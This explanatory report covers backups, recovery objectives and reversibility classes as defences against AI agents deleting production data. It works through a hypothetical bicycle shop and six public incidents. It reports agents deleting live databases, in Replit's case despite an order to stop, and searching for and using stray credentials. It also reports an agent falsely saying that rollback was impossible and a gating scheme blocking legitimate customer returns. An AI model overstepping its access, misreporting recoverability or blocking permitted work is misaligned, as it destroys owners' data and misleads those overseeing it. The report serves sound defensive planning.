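# Backups, deletion protection and recoverability as safeguards against AI agents' mistakes in production

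## What recoverability protects against, and the terms it uses

Recoverability is an operator's ability to restore data and service after something destroys or corrupts them. Operators have long planned for disk failures, fires, administrators' mistakes and extortion. They now also have to plan for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses a command, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next one. Some of these agents have working credentials for live systems, and some have used them to delete live data.

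### What the agents do, and what limits them

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edits software and runs commands on a developer's machine, including commands that change a database. An operations agent maintains a running service. *Execute Mitigations*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, gives an example in which the agent responds to an alert about high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory use at 94%, no recent release, and a record that a restart fixed the same symptom before, so it proposes another restart. After an engineer approves, the agent restarts the service and reports memory use at 42%. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a DevOps Agent that also starts investigating when an alert arrives and proposes fixes.

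Operators limit such an agent with permissions and approvals. Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes permission, which determines whether the agent can reach a resource, from approval, which determines whether it must ask before acting. The Azure agent can run any Azure command its account's permissions allow, except delete commands, which Microsoft blocks. But if the account lacks a permission, the agent shows a button that lets an administrator rerun the command under the administrator's credentials. Although Microsoft recommends approval for production incidents, a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode, where the agent acts without asking.

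Approval also depends on somebody reading the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the software developer Willison pointed out that the other 11% would still have run. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes production changes personally. This advice is more reasonable than the 13.6% suggests, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to read requests that merit attention.

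### Why the provider carries out the call

The usual failures are mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent found, from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test one. The company's internal incident log includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. It also records an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

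A token is a string that stands in for a password, and its scope is the set of things it can do. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the hosting company Railway's side of a case in which a customer's agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious. The customer was PocketOS. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the agent later said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, a copy of the system used for testing, where mistakes should do no harm.

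Railway's interface authenticated the request and ran it, as it would have for a deployment script. The account was authorised to make it, and Railway could not tell from the call whether the request was deliberate or a mistake.

Narrower permissions prevent some of these calls, but an agent that works on data usually needs permission to change it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested small open-weight models on a synthetic shop with production and staging data. In 23 of the 57 trials with permanent loss under default permissions on Valkey, an in-memory database, the loss came from a wipe command meant for staging. Production was in the database where every connection starts, and the agents had not switched to the staging one. This layout was chosen for the experiment, so the count is weak evidence about other installations, but the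 same mistake is possible wherever connections start in production by default.

Kaya and colleagues also tried each vendor's documented least-privilege setup, which withholds most commands that destroy whole tables. In a task about freeing disk space, the database rejected commands to drop or truncate a table, and the agent then deleted rows from it in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Agents under least privilege also found a planted administrator credential and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials.

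### The terms, with one shop as the example

A small, hypothetical online shop sells bicycle parts and receives 30 orders an hour, day and night. It rents a production database server from a cloud provider to hold its tables of customers, products and orders, and keeps a copy on a staging server for tests. On a Tuesday at 14:00, a developer asks a coding agent to clear old test orders out of staging, but the session's connection settings point at production. The agent runs a DELETE on the production orders table, which removes every order.

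The shop has more than one copy of its data, and they behave differently:

- A **replica** is a second server that repeats every change made on the first, usually within a second or so. It takes over if the first server breaks. It also repeats the DELETE.
- A **snapshot** is an image of a disk or database at one instant. It still contains the orders, but providers commonly keep it in the same account as the server.
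- A **backup** is a copy kept so that the operator can rebuild the data after losing the original. The shop makes one every night at 02:00.

The DELETE went through the **data plane**, the interface that reads and writes the database's contents. The agent could also have deleted the whole server through the **control plane**, the interface that creates and removes resources. The Railway deletion was a control-plane call. A safeguard may cover only one of these planes. Microsoft's ban on delete commands covers Azure's command line, but an agent that also has the shop's database password can still empty a table over an ordinary database connection.

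A **failure domain** is everything that one fault or one credential can destroy. A copy can therefore be safe from one event but exposed to another.

| Copy | The server's disk fails | An agent deletes all orders | An agent misuses an account-wide token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Survives | Loses the orders too | The token can delete it |
| Snapshot in the same account | Usually survives | Still holds the orders | The token can delete it |
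| Backup under separate credentials | Survives | Still holds the orders up to 02:00 | Survives |

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines the boundary of a failure domain by identity. A database and its backups share a failure domain if one credential can access both, even if they look separate on the architecture diagram. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't change this, because the process keeps all its capabilities.

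The **recovery point objective (RPO)** is the maximum amount of recent data, measured as a span of time, that an operator accepts losing. Suppose the shop sets its RPO at one hour, or 30 orders. Its nightly backup cannot meet that. The mistake came twelve hours after the last backup, which is therefore missing 360 orders. A mistake just before the next backup at 02:00 would have lost nearly 720.

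Restoring a backup can also erase orders that arrive after the mistake. The shop stays open until 15:00, so 30 new orders enter the emptied table, and copying the old backup over that table would erase them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this with files in *Can You Undo It?*. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original bytes, but in both scenarios where another person had written something since, it destroyed what they had written. They note that undoing a database change can likewise erase a new row while leaving the database looking exactly as it did before the agent acted.

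The **retention window** is how long the operator or provider keeps deleted data or a backup before destroying it. The shop keeps seven nightly backups. If an agent sets wrong prices and nobody notices for nine days, all seven backups contain the wrong prices. Some windows are far shorter, such as the 480 seconds that ClickHouse, an analytics database, allows by default for restoring a dropped table.

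### How long the damage lasts

The **recovery time objective (RTO)** is the longest time an operator accepts before the service works again. The shop sets it at four hours. The damage lasts for the sum of three periods:

time damaged = detection + decision + restoration

At 14:50 a customer writes that her order has vanished, so detection takes 50 minutes. The team needs another 25 minutes to find the cause, stop the agent, close the shop and choose the 02:00 backup. Restoring and checking it takes 2 hours 15 minutes. The shop reopens at 17:30, three and a half hours after the mistake and half an hour under the objective.

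If the mistake instead happens at 23:00 and no employee notices until 08:00, the total is 11 hours 40 minutes, even though decision and restoration take as long as before. A faster restore could not meet the objective, because detection alone took more than twice the permitted time. An organization that starts timing at discovery would record 2 hours 40 minutes in both cases.

An operator cannot count on the agent's own report to shorten the time it takes to detect damage. In at least 20% of the trials by Kaya and colleagues in which the agent caused damage, it left no usable account of it, mostly because it reached its turn limit before reporting. The shop would do better with an alarm that goes off when the number of orders suddenly falls.

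### How an agent's mistake differs from a disk failure and from ransomware

Operators built much of their redundancy to handle hardware failures, such as a failed disk that damages only one copy of the data. But when an agent with valid credentials makes a mistaken change, the system accepts it as legitimate and copies it to every replica, as designed.

Speed is another difference. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a developer's allegation against Claude Code. If it is accurate, the deletion ran at about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone reading along to have stopped it in time.

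Unlike a broken disk, an agent may also try to repair the damage it caused. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retells a case with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. A command to create a directory failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent directory, destroying them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in that same directory. Vanlightly concludes that the mistaken belief that caused the damage also undermines the repair, so the means of recovery should sit outside the agent. The shop should therefore stop the agent at the start of the decision period, before anyone asks it to help.

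Ransomware is closer to an agent's mistake in one respect, because the attacker also uses credentials the system accepts. The attacker has good reason to destroy the backups, since a victim who can restore the data has little reason to pay. An agent has no such motive, but it may delete the backups anyway. Kaya and colleagues counted 392 trials with permanent loss under default permissions, and in 215 of them the only protected data lost was a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of these, the agent's instructions were to remove everything not on a list, and the copy wasn't on it. In the other 61, the agent was freeing disk space, and the copy was the easiest thing to drop because it was large and no application used it.

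### Prevention first, or recovery first

One approach is to focus on preventing the harmful action. Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, with a separate grant for each write that covers one named operation on one target for a limited time. Prevention is valuable because even a successful restoration takes the shop an afternoon and may lose it several hundred orders. Some effects cannot be reversed at all, such as Vanlightly's example of an email that the wrong person has already read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it warrants beforehand. Kaya and colleagues found a clear benefit where permissions withheld the harmful command. On Valkey, least privilege cut the share of trials that permanently lost original rows from 11.1% to zero.

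The other view is that prevention will eventually fail, so the operator should design recovery before deciding how much to let the agent do. Microsoft, writing on its Command Line site in August 2026, assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing. It accepts human review for irreversible, high-consequence actions, but argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. The same experiment also supports this view. On PostgreSQL, 21 of 432 trials lost original rows with full privileges and 21 of 432 with least privilege, because most of those losses came from ordinary row changes that least privilege still allowed. The recount of original rows was added after the results were known, and the models were small, so neither rate transfers to a commercial agent.

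The two views disagree more about what to build first than about what to build. The recovery-first view depends on the claim that recovery still works when permission restrictions fail. Kaya and colleagues offer evidence for this from a test in which they applied 21 scripted mistakes to PostgreSQL. Without a backup, 17 caused permanent loss; with the vendor's documented minimum backup, none did. However, they had made that backup just before the mistake, with no customer orders in between. They also point to three public incidents in which a layer the agent could not reach saved the data, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

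Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported on a Russian security news site that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for the test environment, and that the backups saved only part of the data. For the claim to hold at the bicycle shop, a copy must be out of reach of the credential that failed, be recent enough to meet the RPO, and still exist when somebody notices the problem, and somebody must be able to restore it.

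## What saved the data, or failed to, when agents deleted it

Six public cases from July 2025 to November 2026 are detailed enough to show what happened after the deletion. In four, the owner recovered everything, as far as has been reported. In one, the owner recovered or rebuilt most of the content, and in one, the finished work is gone. The full recoveries are only partly reassuring, because in two of them the data came from a copy that the owner could not see and had not planned on.

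### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS, the Railway customer whose agent deleted a production volume, makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The volume, a virtual disk attached to a running service, held the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, it hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume with a single volumeDelete call to Railway, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

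Abdelwahab explains that users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A 48-hour delay would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because its founder, Jer Crane, was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and could have cancelled the deletion himself.

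Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Railway stored its volume backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted them, and that his newest usable backup was three months old. When he published this, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS was running on the old backup, which lacked three months of reservations and new customers. People were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the companies reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was also still billing some newer customers who were no longer in the database, a problem he expected to take weeks to sort out.

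Abdelwahab, writing after the recovery, describes the backups differently. Railway keeps scheduled backups if the customer sets them up. It also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, in case of a hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He writes that the API call set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and everything that depends on it, and that this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway then recovered the database, and by his account the customer has all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane confirmed the recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days.

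Most of the difference comes from timing, since Crane was writing during the outage. But the two accounts conflict on whether the volume's own backups still existed. Railway's *Backups* documentation supports Crane: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, which would hardly be necessary if the call had only hidden them. He does not state which copy the data came from. The disaster backups are the most likely source, but this is an inference.

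PocketOS could not have planned on Railway's disaster backup, because Railway's documentation does not mention disaster backups. It covers only ordinary backups, with daily ones kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. PocketOS could therefore have counted only on limiting its loss to three months of data, though it apparently lost almost nothing in the end. Two days is also twelve times the four hours that the bicycle shop allows itself. Neither account explains what happened to the bookings that customers entered while PocketOS was running on the old backup, which Railway's copy could not have contained.

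In May 2026 another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported a loss that this kind of rescue did not cover. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, posted on the company's support forum, said that an SQL command had removed the tables of a production database with bookings, customers and financial records. The dashboard showed no backups, so the customer asked Railway to check its disaster backups, as it had for PocketOS. A respondent, whom the thread does not identify as Railway staff, replied that the PocketOS call had deleted a volume, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The safeguard therefore covered deletions made through Railway's control plane, but not SQL commands run inside the database. The thread does not mention an agent, though an agent could send the same command. The customer closed the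 thread while still trying to rebuild the data from the write-ahead log.

### DataTalks.Club and the snapshot only AWS could find, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in an AWS database. He managed the platform with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and keeps a state file listing the resources it controls. Writing as alexeyondata, Grigorev recounts the events hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

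On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the same Terraform setup. Sharing the setup saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month, but it meant a single failure could affect both projects. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. While the agent was cleaning these up, Grigorev gave it an archive from the old machine. The agent unpacked the old state file and ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted everything listed in that file, including the database, the network and the load balancers.

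AWS took an automatic snapshot of the database every night at 2:00, and Grigorev was relying on it. At about 23:00 he looked for snapshots in the AWS console and found none. The event log showed that the 2:00 backup had taken place, but he could not open the backup from the entry. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got an answer within about 40 minutes. The support staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but they found a snapshot that his console did not show. After a long phone call and an internal escalation, AWS restored this snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev rebuilt the database from it and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers.

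He writes that AWS restored everything, and Fortune (2026) also reports that he recovered his data with AWS's help. But he does not give the age of the snapshot. The last nightly one was 21 hours old when the agent ran the command, so some of that Thursday's submissions may be missing. The row count doesn't show whether they are, because he gives no count from before the deletion. While he waited, he was planning how to reconstruct the course then in progress, and he expected the older courses to be lost permanently.

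Grigorev blames himself, among other things, for never fully testing a restoration. A test could have shown him earlier that the automatic snapshots would be deleted with the database. PocketOS also learned only after the deletion that its backups had not survived. Neither owner could start the recovery himself. Recovery depended on whether the provider happened to hold another copy and how soon its engineers could restore it.

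### Copies that the owner could reach: Replit and Dropbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted the production database after he had ordered it to stop making changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

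Replit had a rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint. The agent told Lemkin that rollback did not support databases and that it had destroyed every version. Both claims were false. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverts database changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post from 19 July, a day after Lemkin made the deletion public, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover, so somebody should check an agent's claims about recoverability. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation.

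Accounts differ on who ran the rollback. Vanlightly credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. No account records how much work was lost, although a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. The quick-start guide describes rollback as covering the development environment, so it may have restored the live data because SaaStr's app used one database for both development and production. That same setup had exposed the live data to the agent.

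William Baude lost documents rather than a production database, but he recovered them in a similar way. In November 2026 Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes the message he came back to, in which Claude said that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, that it had not restored them, and that he might be able to get them back from Dropbox. He used Dropbox's version history and reports that he recovered every file.

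Dropbox normally copies a deletion to every synchronised device, much as the bicycle shop's replica repeats the DELETE, so recovery depended on the earlier versions Dropbox had stored. Baude's agent accurately told him what was missing and where to look, whereas Lemkin's agent told him to give up. People can't easily tell during an incident whether an agent's advice about recovery is right.

### Partial recovery and a failed backup

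The Supabase case of July 2026, which Antipov reported from the developer's Reddit post, lies between full recovery and total loss. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a database hosted on Supabase. The agent ran a command in Prisma, a toolkit for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma does this by replaying old changes in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, confirms that the tool empties the shadow database on every run without requesting confirmation.

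The reset wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, were not recreated because the outdated files that Prisma replayed did not include them. The agent noticed within minutes and told the developer, who refilled the database from backups and from information that survived elsewhere, but also had to rebuild parts of the site.

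According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Rebuilding is not equivalent to recovery, because a developer can rewrite a tool description but not another person's review. Neither Antipov nor the database reports how old the backups were, how long the repair took or exactly what stayed lost. The consequences were small because it was a personal project.

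Another developer had to do the whole recovery by hand. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how Google's Antigravity coding tool wiped a Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's login. The app had only a few active clients, so the work was manageable.

The Swedish reality competition *The Challenge* had a backup system, but it failed. In October 2026 the channel TV4 moved the new season's premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027 because the production company, Mastiff, had lost the finished edit. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone.

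TV4 disputes the agent's role, though its explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first cited a technical fault. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that an AI agent had not acted independently and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes Lindqvist as calling the AI story untrue, while Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interprets her comments as leaving open the possibility of some AI involvement. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

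A working backup would have allowed recovery whether a person or an agent deleted the files. Nobody has explained publicly why the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. PocketOS similarly reconstructed bookings from Stripe and email. Such source material limits the damage, but working from it takes far longer than restoring a finished copy.

### Why the cases give no success rate

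Four of the six cases ended in recovery, but this sample is too selective to show how often recovery works. The cases are public because somebody chose to publish them or talk to a journalist. A team that restores last night's backup within an hour has little to write about, and a company that permanently loses its customers' data has reasons to keep quiet. These omissions bias the count in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the public cases make recovery look better or worse than it is. Nobody knows how many agents have production credentials or how often they delete something.

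Most of the details also come from the people involved. For DataTalks.Club and the Supabase project, the owner is almost the only source. Railway and Prisma used their posts to present product changes. Crane had a large public audience when he asked for help, and Grigorev paid for faster support, so another customer might wait longer or get a different answer.

Owners can also be wrong about the cause. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) accused Railway's AI agent of swapping a full volume for an empty one. Someone replied in the thread that all 433 MiB of data were still on the volume and that an outage had corrupted the database's log. By then the website had been down for a week. The person who replied advised making a backup before the repair, but the customer answered that the cheaper Railway plan did not allow it.

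Incident collections are an unreliable guide to whether deleted data was recovered, because an entry may reflect only the first reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, still records "significant data loss" and does not mention that Railway recovered the data. A count of permanent losses based on such entries would wrongly include PocketOS.

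### The six cases compared

| Case | What disappeared | Safeguard beforehand | What brought it back | Time | Final loss | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records of 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | Rollback to a checkpoint | The rollback, which the agent had called impossible | About a day after the public complaint | Any edits after the checkpoint; amount unknown | SaaStr; Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
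| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database with 2.5 years of coursework, and its visible snapshots | Nightly snapshots, which went with the database | A snapshot that only AWS could see | About 24 hours | None reported; some recent submissions possible | Grigorev |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database; the fate of its backups is disputed | Volume backups; a 48-hour delay in the dashboard only; off-site copies unknown to the customer | Railway, probably from an off-site copy | Two days | None, according to Railway; three months of data until then | Crane, Abdelwahab, Computing |
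| Supabase project, July 2026 | Contents of all 22 tables | Backups of unknown age | Backups, other sources and rebuilding | Not reported | Some content; amount unknown | The developer, through Antipov |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Finished edit of a season; agent's role disputed | A backup that failed | Nothing; Mastiff must edit the raw footage again | Premiere delayed to 2027 | Several hundred days of work | TV4 on the loss; Aftonbladet's unnamed sources on the agent |
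| William Baude, November 2026 | Current syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Dropbox version history | The version history | Not reported | None | Baude, through NDTV |

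## Listing what an agent could destroy and setting recovery targets

Crane and Grigorev found out what their backups covered only after an agent had deleted their databases. An operator can find out beforehand by listing every resource an agent could damage and writing down, for each one, how to restore it, how much recent data the business can lose and how soon the business needs it back. Some resources on the list can't be recovered, and for those the operator has to rely on preventing the damaging action.

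### Following the credentials

Jarmak starts from an agent's credentials and traces what they give access to. The tools named in the agent's instructions are a poor starting point because they leave out whatever else it can reach from where it runs. An agent that cannot delete a snapshot itself may be able to assume a backup administrator's role, edit an access policy, read a stored administrator token, or ask a helper service with broader rights to make the call.

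At the bicycle shop, the developer would proceed like this:

1. She collects every credential that the agent's process can read. On her laptop these are the database password, a cloud login, a token for the code repository, and keys for the email and payment services.
2. For each credential, she looks up which roles it can assume and what those roles can change. The cloud login cannot edit the shop's DNS records, which tell browsers where to find its website, but it can assume a deployment role that can.
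3. She lists the services that act on the agent's behalf. The repository token only changes code, but the shop's deployment system runs that code with administrator rights, so the agent can indirectly change almost anything in the cloud account.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 for every role or service she finds, until nothing new turns up.

Jarmak also recommends testing the agent's permissions by making the calls. A forbidden write should fail under the agent's ordinary identity. An identity with temporary extra rights should succeed at the one operation it needs and fail at neighbouring destructive ones. The shop should run these tests on a scratch database under the same policy, because a delete that unexpectedly succeeds will really delete data. The results apply only to the configuration tested, so somebody has to repeat the tests whenever a role, scope or endpoint changes.

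Read access belongs on the list too, because an agent's output may expose anything the agent can read. Jarmak directly supports this advice with only two self-reported accounts by practitioners. One of them also describes the opposite problem, in which agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information.

### What a database backup leaves out

A database backup normally contains the tables and their contents. The shop needs several other things before it can reopen:

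- Object storage holds files such as product photos and invoices. The database stores only their names, so a restored database can point to photos that no longer exist. The shop needs a second copy of the files in another account.
- DNS records sit with the domain provider. The shop can enter them again if it keeps an up-to-date list in version control.
- Secrets are the passwords and keys that the shop's programs use to log in to the database, the payment service and so on. The shop can keep copies outside the cloud account, or have each service issue new ones and then update every program that uses them.
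- Encryption keys decide whether the backup is of any use, because nobody can read an encrypted backup without its key. The shop needs a second copy of the key, or a provider that can still cancel the key's deletion.
- Access policies determine which people and programs can use each resource. Without them, the shop's own website may be unable to connect to the restored database. Terraform can recreate the policies if its files describe them.
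- Terraform's state file was what Grigorev was missing when his trouble began. The shop can keep earlier versions of the file, or register each resource again by hand.

The copies also have to come from the same point in time. If the shop restores its orders from 02:00 and its invoices from 14:00, it will have twelve hours of invoices for orders that are not in the database.

### Five classes of action

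IMDA, a Singapore government agency for media and digital technology, says an agent's risk depends partly on the scope and reversibility of its actions and on its level of autonomy. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes by how reversible they are.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
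| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without explicit authorization |

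Exact restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state. The agent must already have permission to write that state back without another person's help, and no one outside must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can fail these conditions even when the data can be restored. If the shop keeps its backup under credentials that the agent does not have, as it should, the agent cannot restore the orders it deleted, so the deletion is R3 even though the data is safe. A wrong price also fails the conditions because, although the agent can put the old price back, customers may already have bought at the wrong one.

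A class describes one call in one environment, so the same tool can fall into several classes depending on its arguments. If a call has several effects, the least recoverable one determines the class, and a call that no rule covers counts as R4. An operator can move some calls to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but the original class applies unless the copy is confirmed before the call goes ahead. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) has four similar classes, and its example of an irreversible action is deleting unique data without a backup.

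### Ratings for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents. They rated 333 tools R0 (no effect), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible), so 57% of the 203 tools with any effect count as irreversible. These are draft ratings, prepared with AI assistance, and they do not measure how often agents use the irreversible tools.

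MCP tools can also carry annotations from their developers. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as destructive. But a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so client programs must not rely on the hints unless they come from a trusted server. None of the hints covers how to undo a call, who could undo it, or how long that stays possible.

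Waghmare and Sufi could verify the hints and translate them into classes for 481 of the tools. The resulting class differed from their own rating for 118 of these, about a quarter. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates to R2. If an operator required approval for class R2 and above, using the hints instead of the ratings would remove the requirement from 20 tools and add it to 41 others.

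Neither set of labels is reliable enough to treat as correct. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, but 139 of these ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches, so the review is weak confirmation. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Ratings matched in 58 of 68 cases at the two ends, R0 and R4, but in only 17 of the 80 cases in between. Of the 31 tools in R1, the class where an agent may change something without asking, the review left one there and moved 30 to a higher class. An operator could reasonably use the registry to find calls that need attention, but should not treat its R1 rating as permission for an agent to act without asking.

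### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that has to find a way to undo a tool call before allowing it. For each tool that changes something, a person first writes down what could undo its effect and scores that step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1. An undo that works only under a certain condition keeps its score while the condition holds. Compensation scores lower, depending on what it leaves unrecovered, and an action with an irreversible outside effect scores 0.

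When an agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR starts from the last, looks up an undo step for each and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step:

score of the sequence = lowest score of any step in it

POLAR blocks the calls if a step is missing or the score is below 0.80. Suppose a shop's agent proposes to cancel a supplier's delivery and email the waiting customers. Cancelling might score 0.85, because the shop can reorder for a small fee. The email scores 0, so the sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

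Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six models. The average task reward, which measures whether the agent did its job, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the retail tasks, one of them by 0.24. The calls that POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are entitled to request.

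POLAR's airline gains may have come largely from blocking changes rather than from searching for ways to undo them. In one variant, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses as a way to undo a change. The airline's tools had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version run alongside it. Task reward also doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody had labelled which of the blocked calls were harmful.

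POLAR also never runs the undo sequence it finds. Like an R1 rating, its approval depends on somebody having described correctly what undoes what.

### Effects that no backup reverses

A backup restores only stored data. If an agent sends the shop's customer list to a stranger, the stranger still has the list after the database is restored. Restoring it also doesn't undo messages that people have read or payments that have settled. An outage can't be reversed either. Customers who found the shop closed may have bought their brake pads elsewhere, and Zhai and colleagues treat elapsed time as unrecoverable.

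These effects are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls. Claude classified the calls but could not tell production from tests, and the sample overrepresents jobs with many small steps, such as editing files. The 0.8% figure is compatible with the registry's 115 irreversible tools because it measures the share of calls, and agents may rarely call those tools.

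Compensation helps where the remaining loss has a known limit. Zhai and colleagues give the example of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. If the shop's agent charges 40 customers twice for a $60 order, the shop can refund $2,400 and pay the transaction fees. But a customer whose account was overdrawn may also owe a bank fee, so Waghmare and Sufi do not treat a refund function as proof that an action is compensable. The shop would have to decide in advance which extra costs it will cover.

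The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each position makes sense for some emails. A correction works quite well for a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of an attached customer list. An agent with permission to send email can usually make both mistakes, so the shop should plan for a leaked attachment.

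With a leaked password, the shop can replace it and stop further use. It cannot recall what somebody read in the meantime.

### Setting the RPO and RTO from the cost of loss

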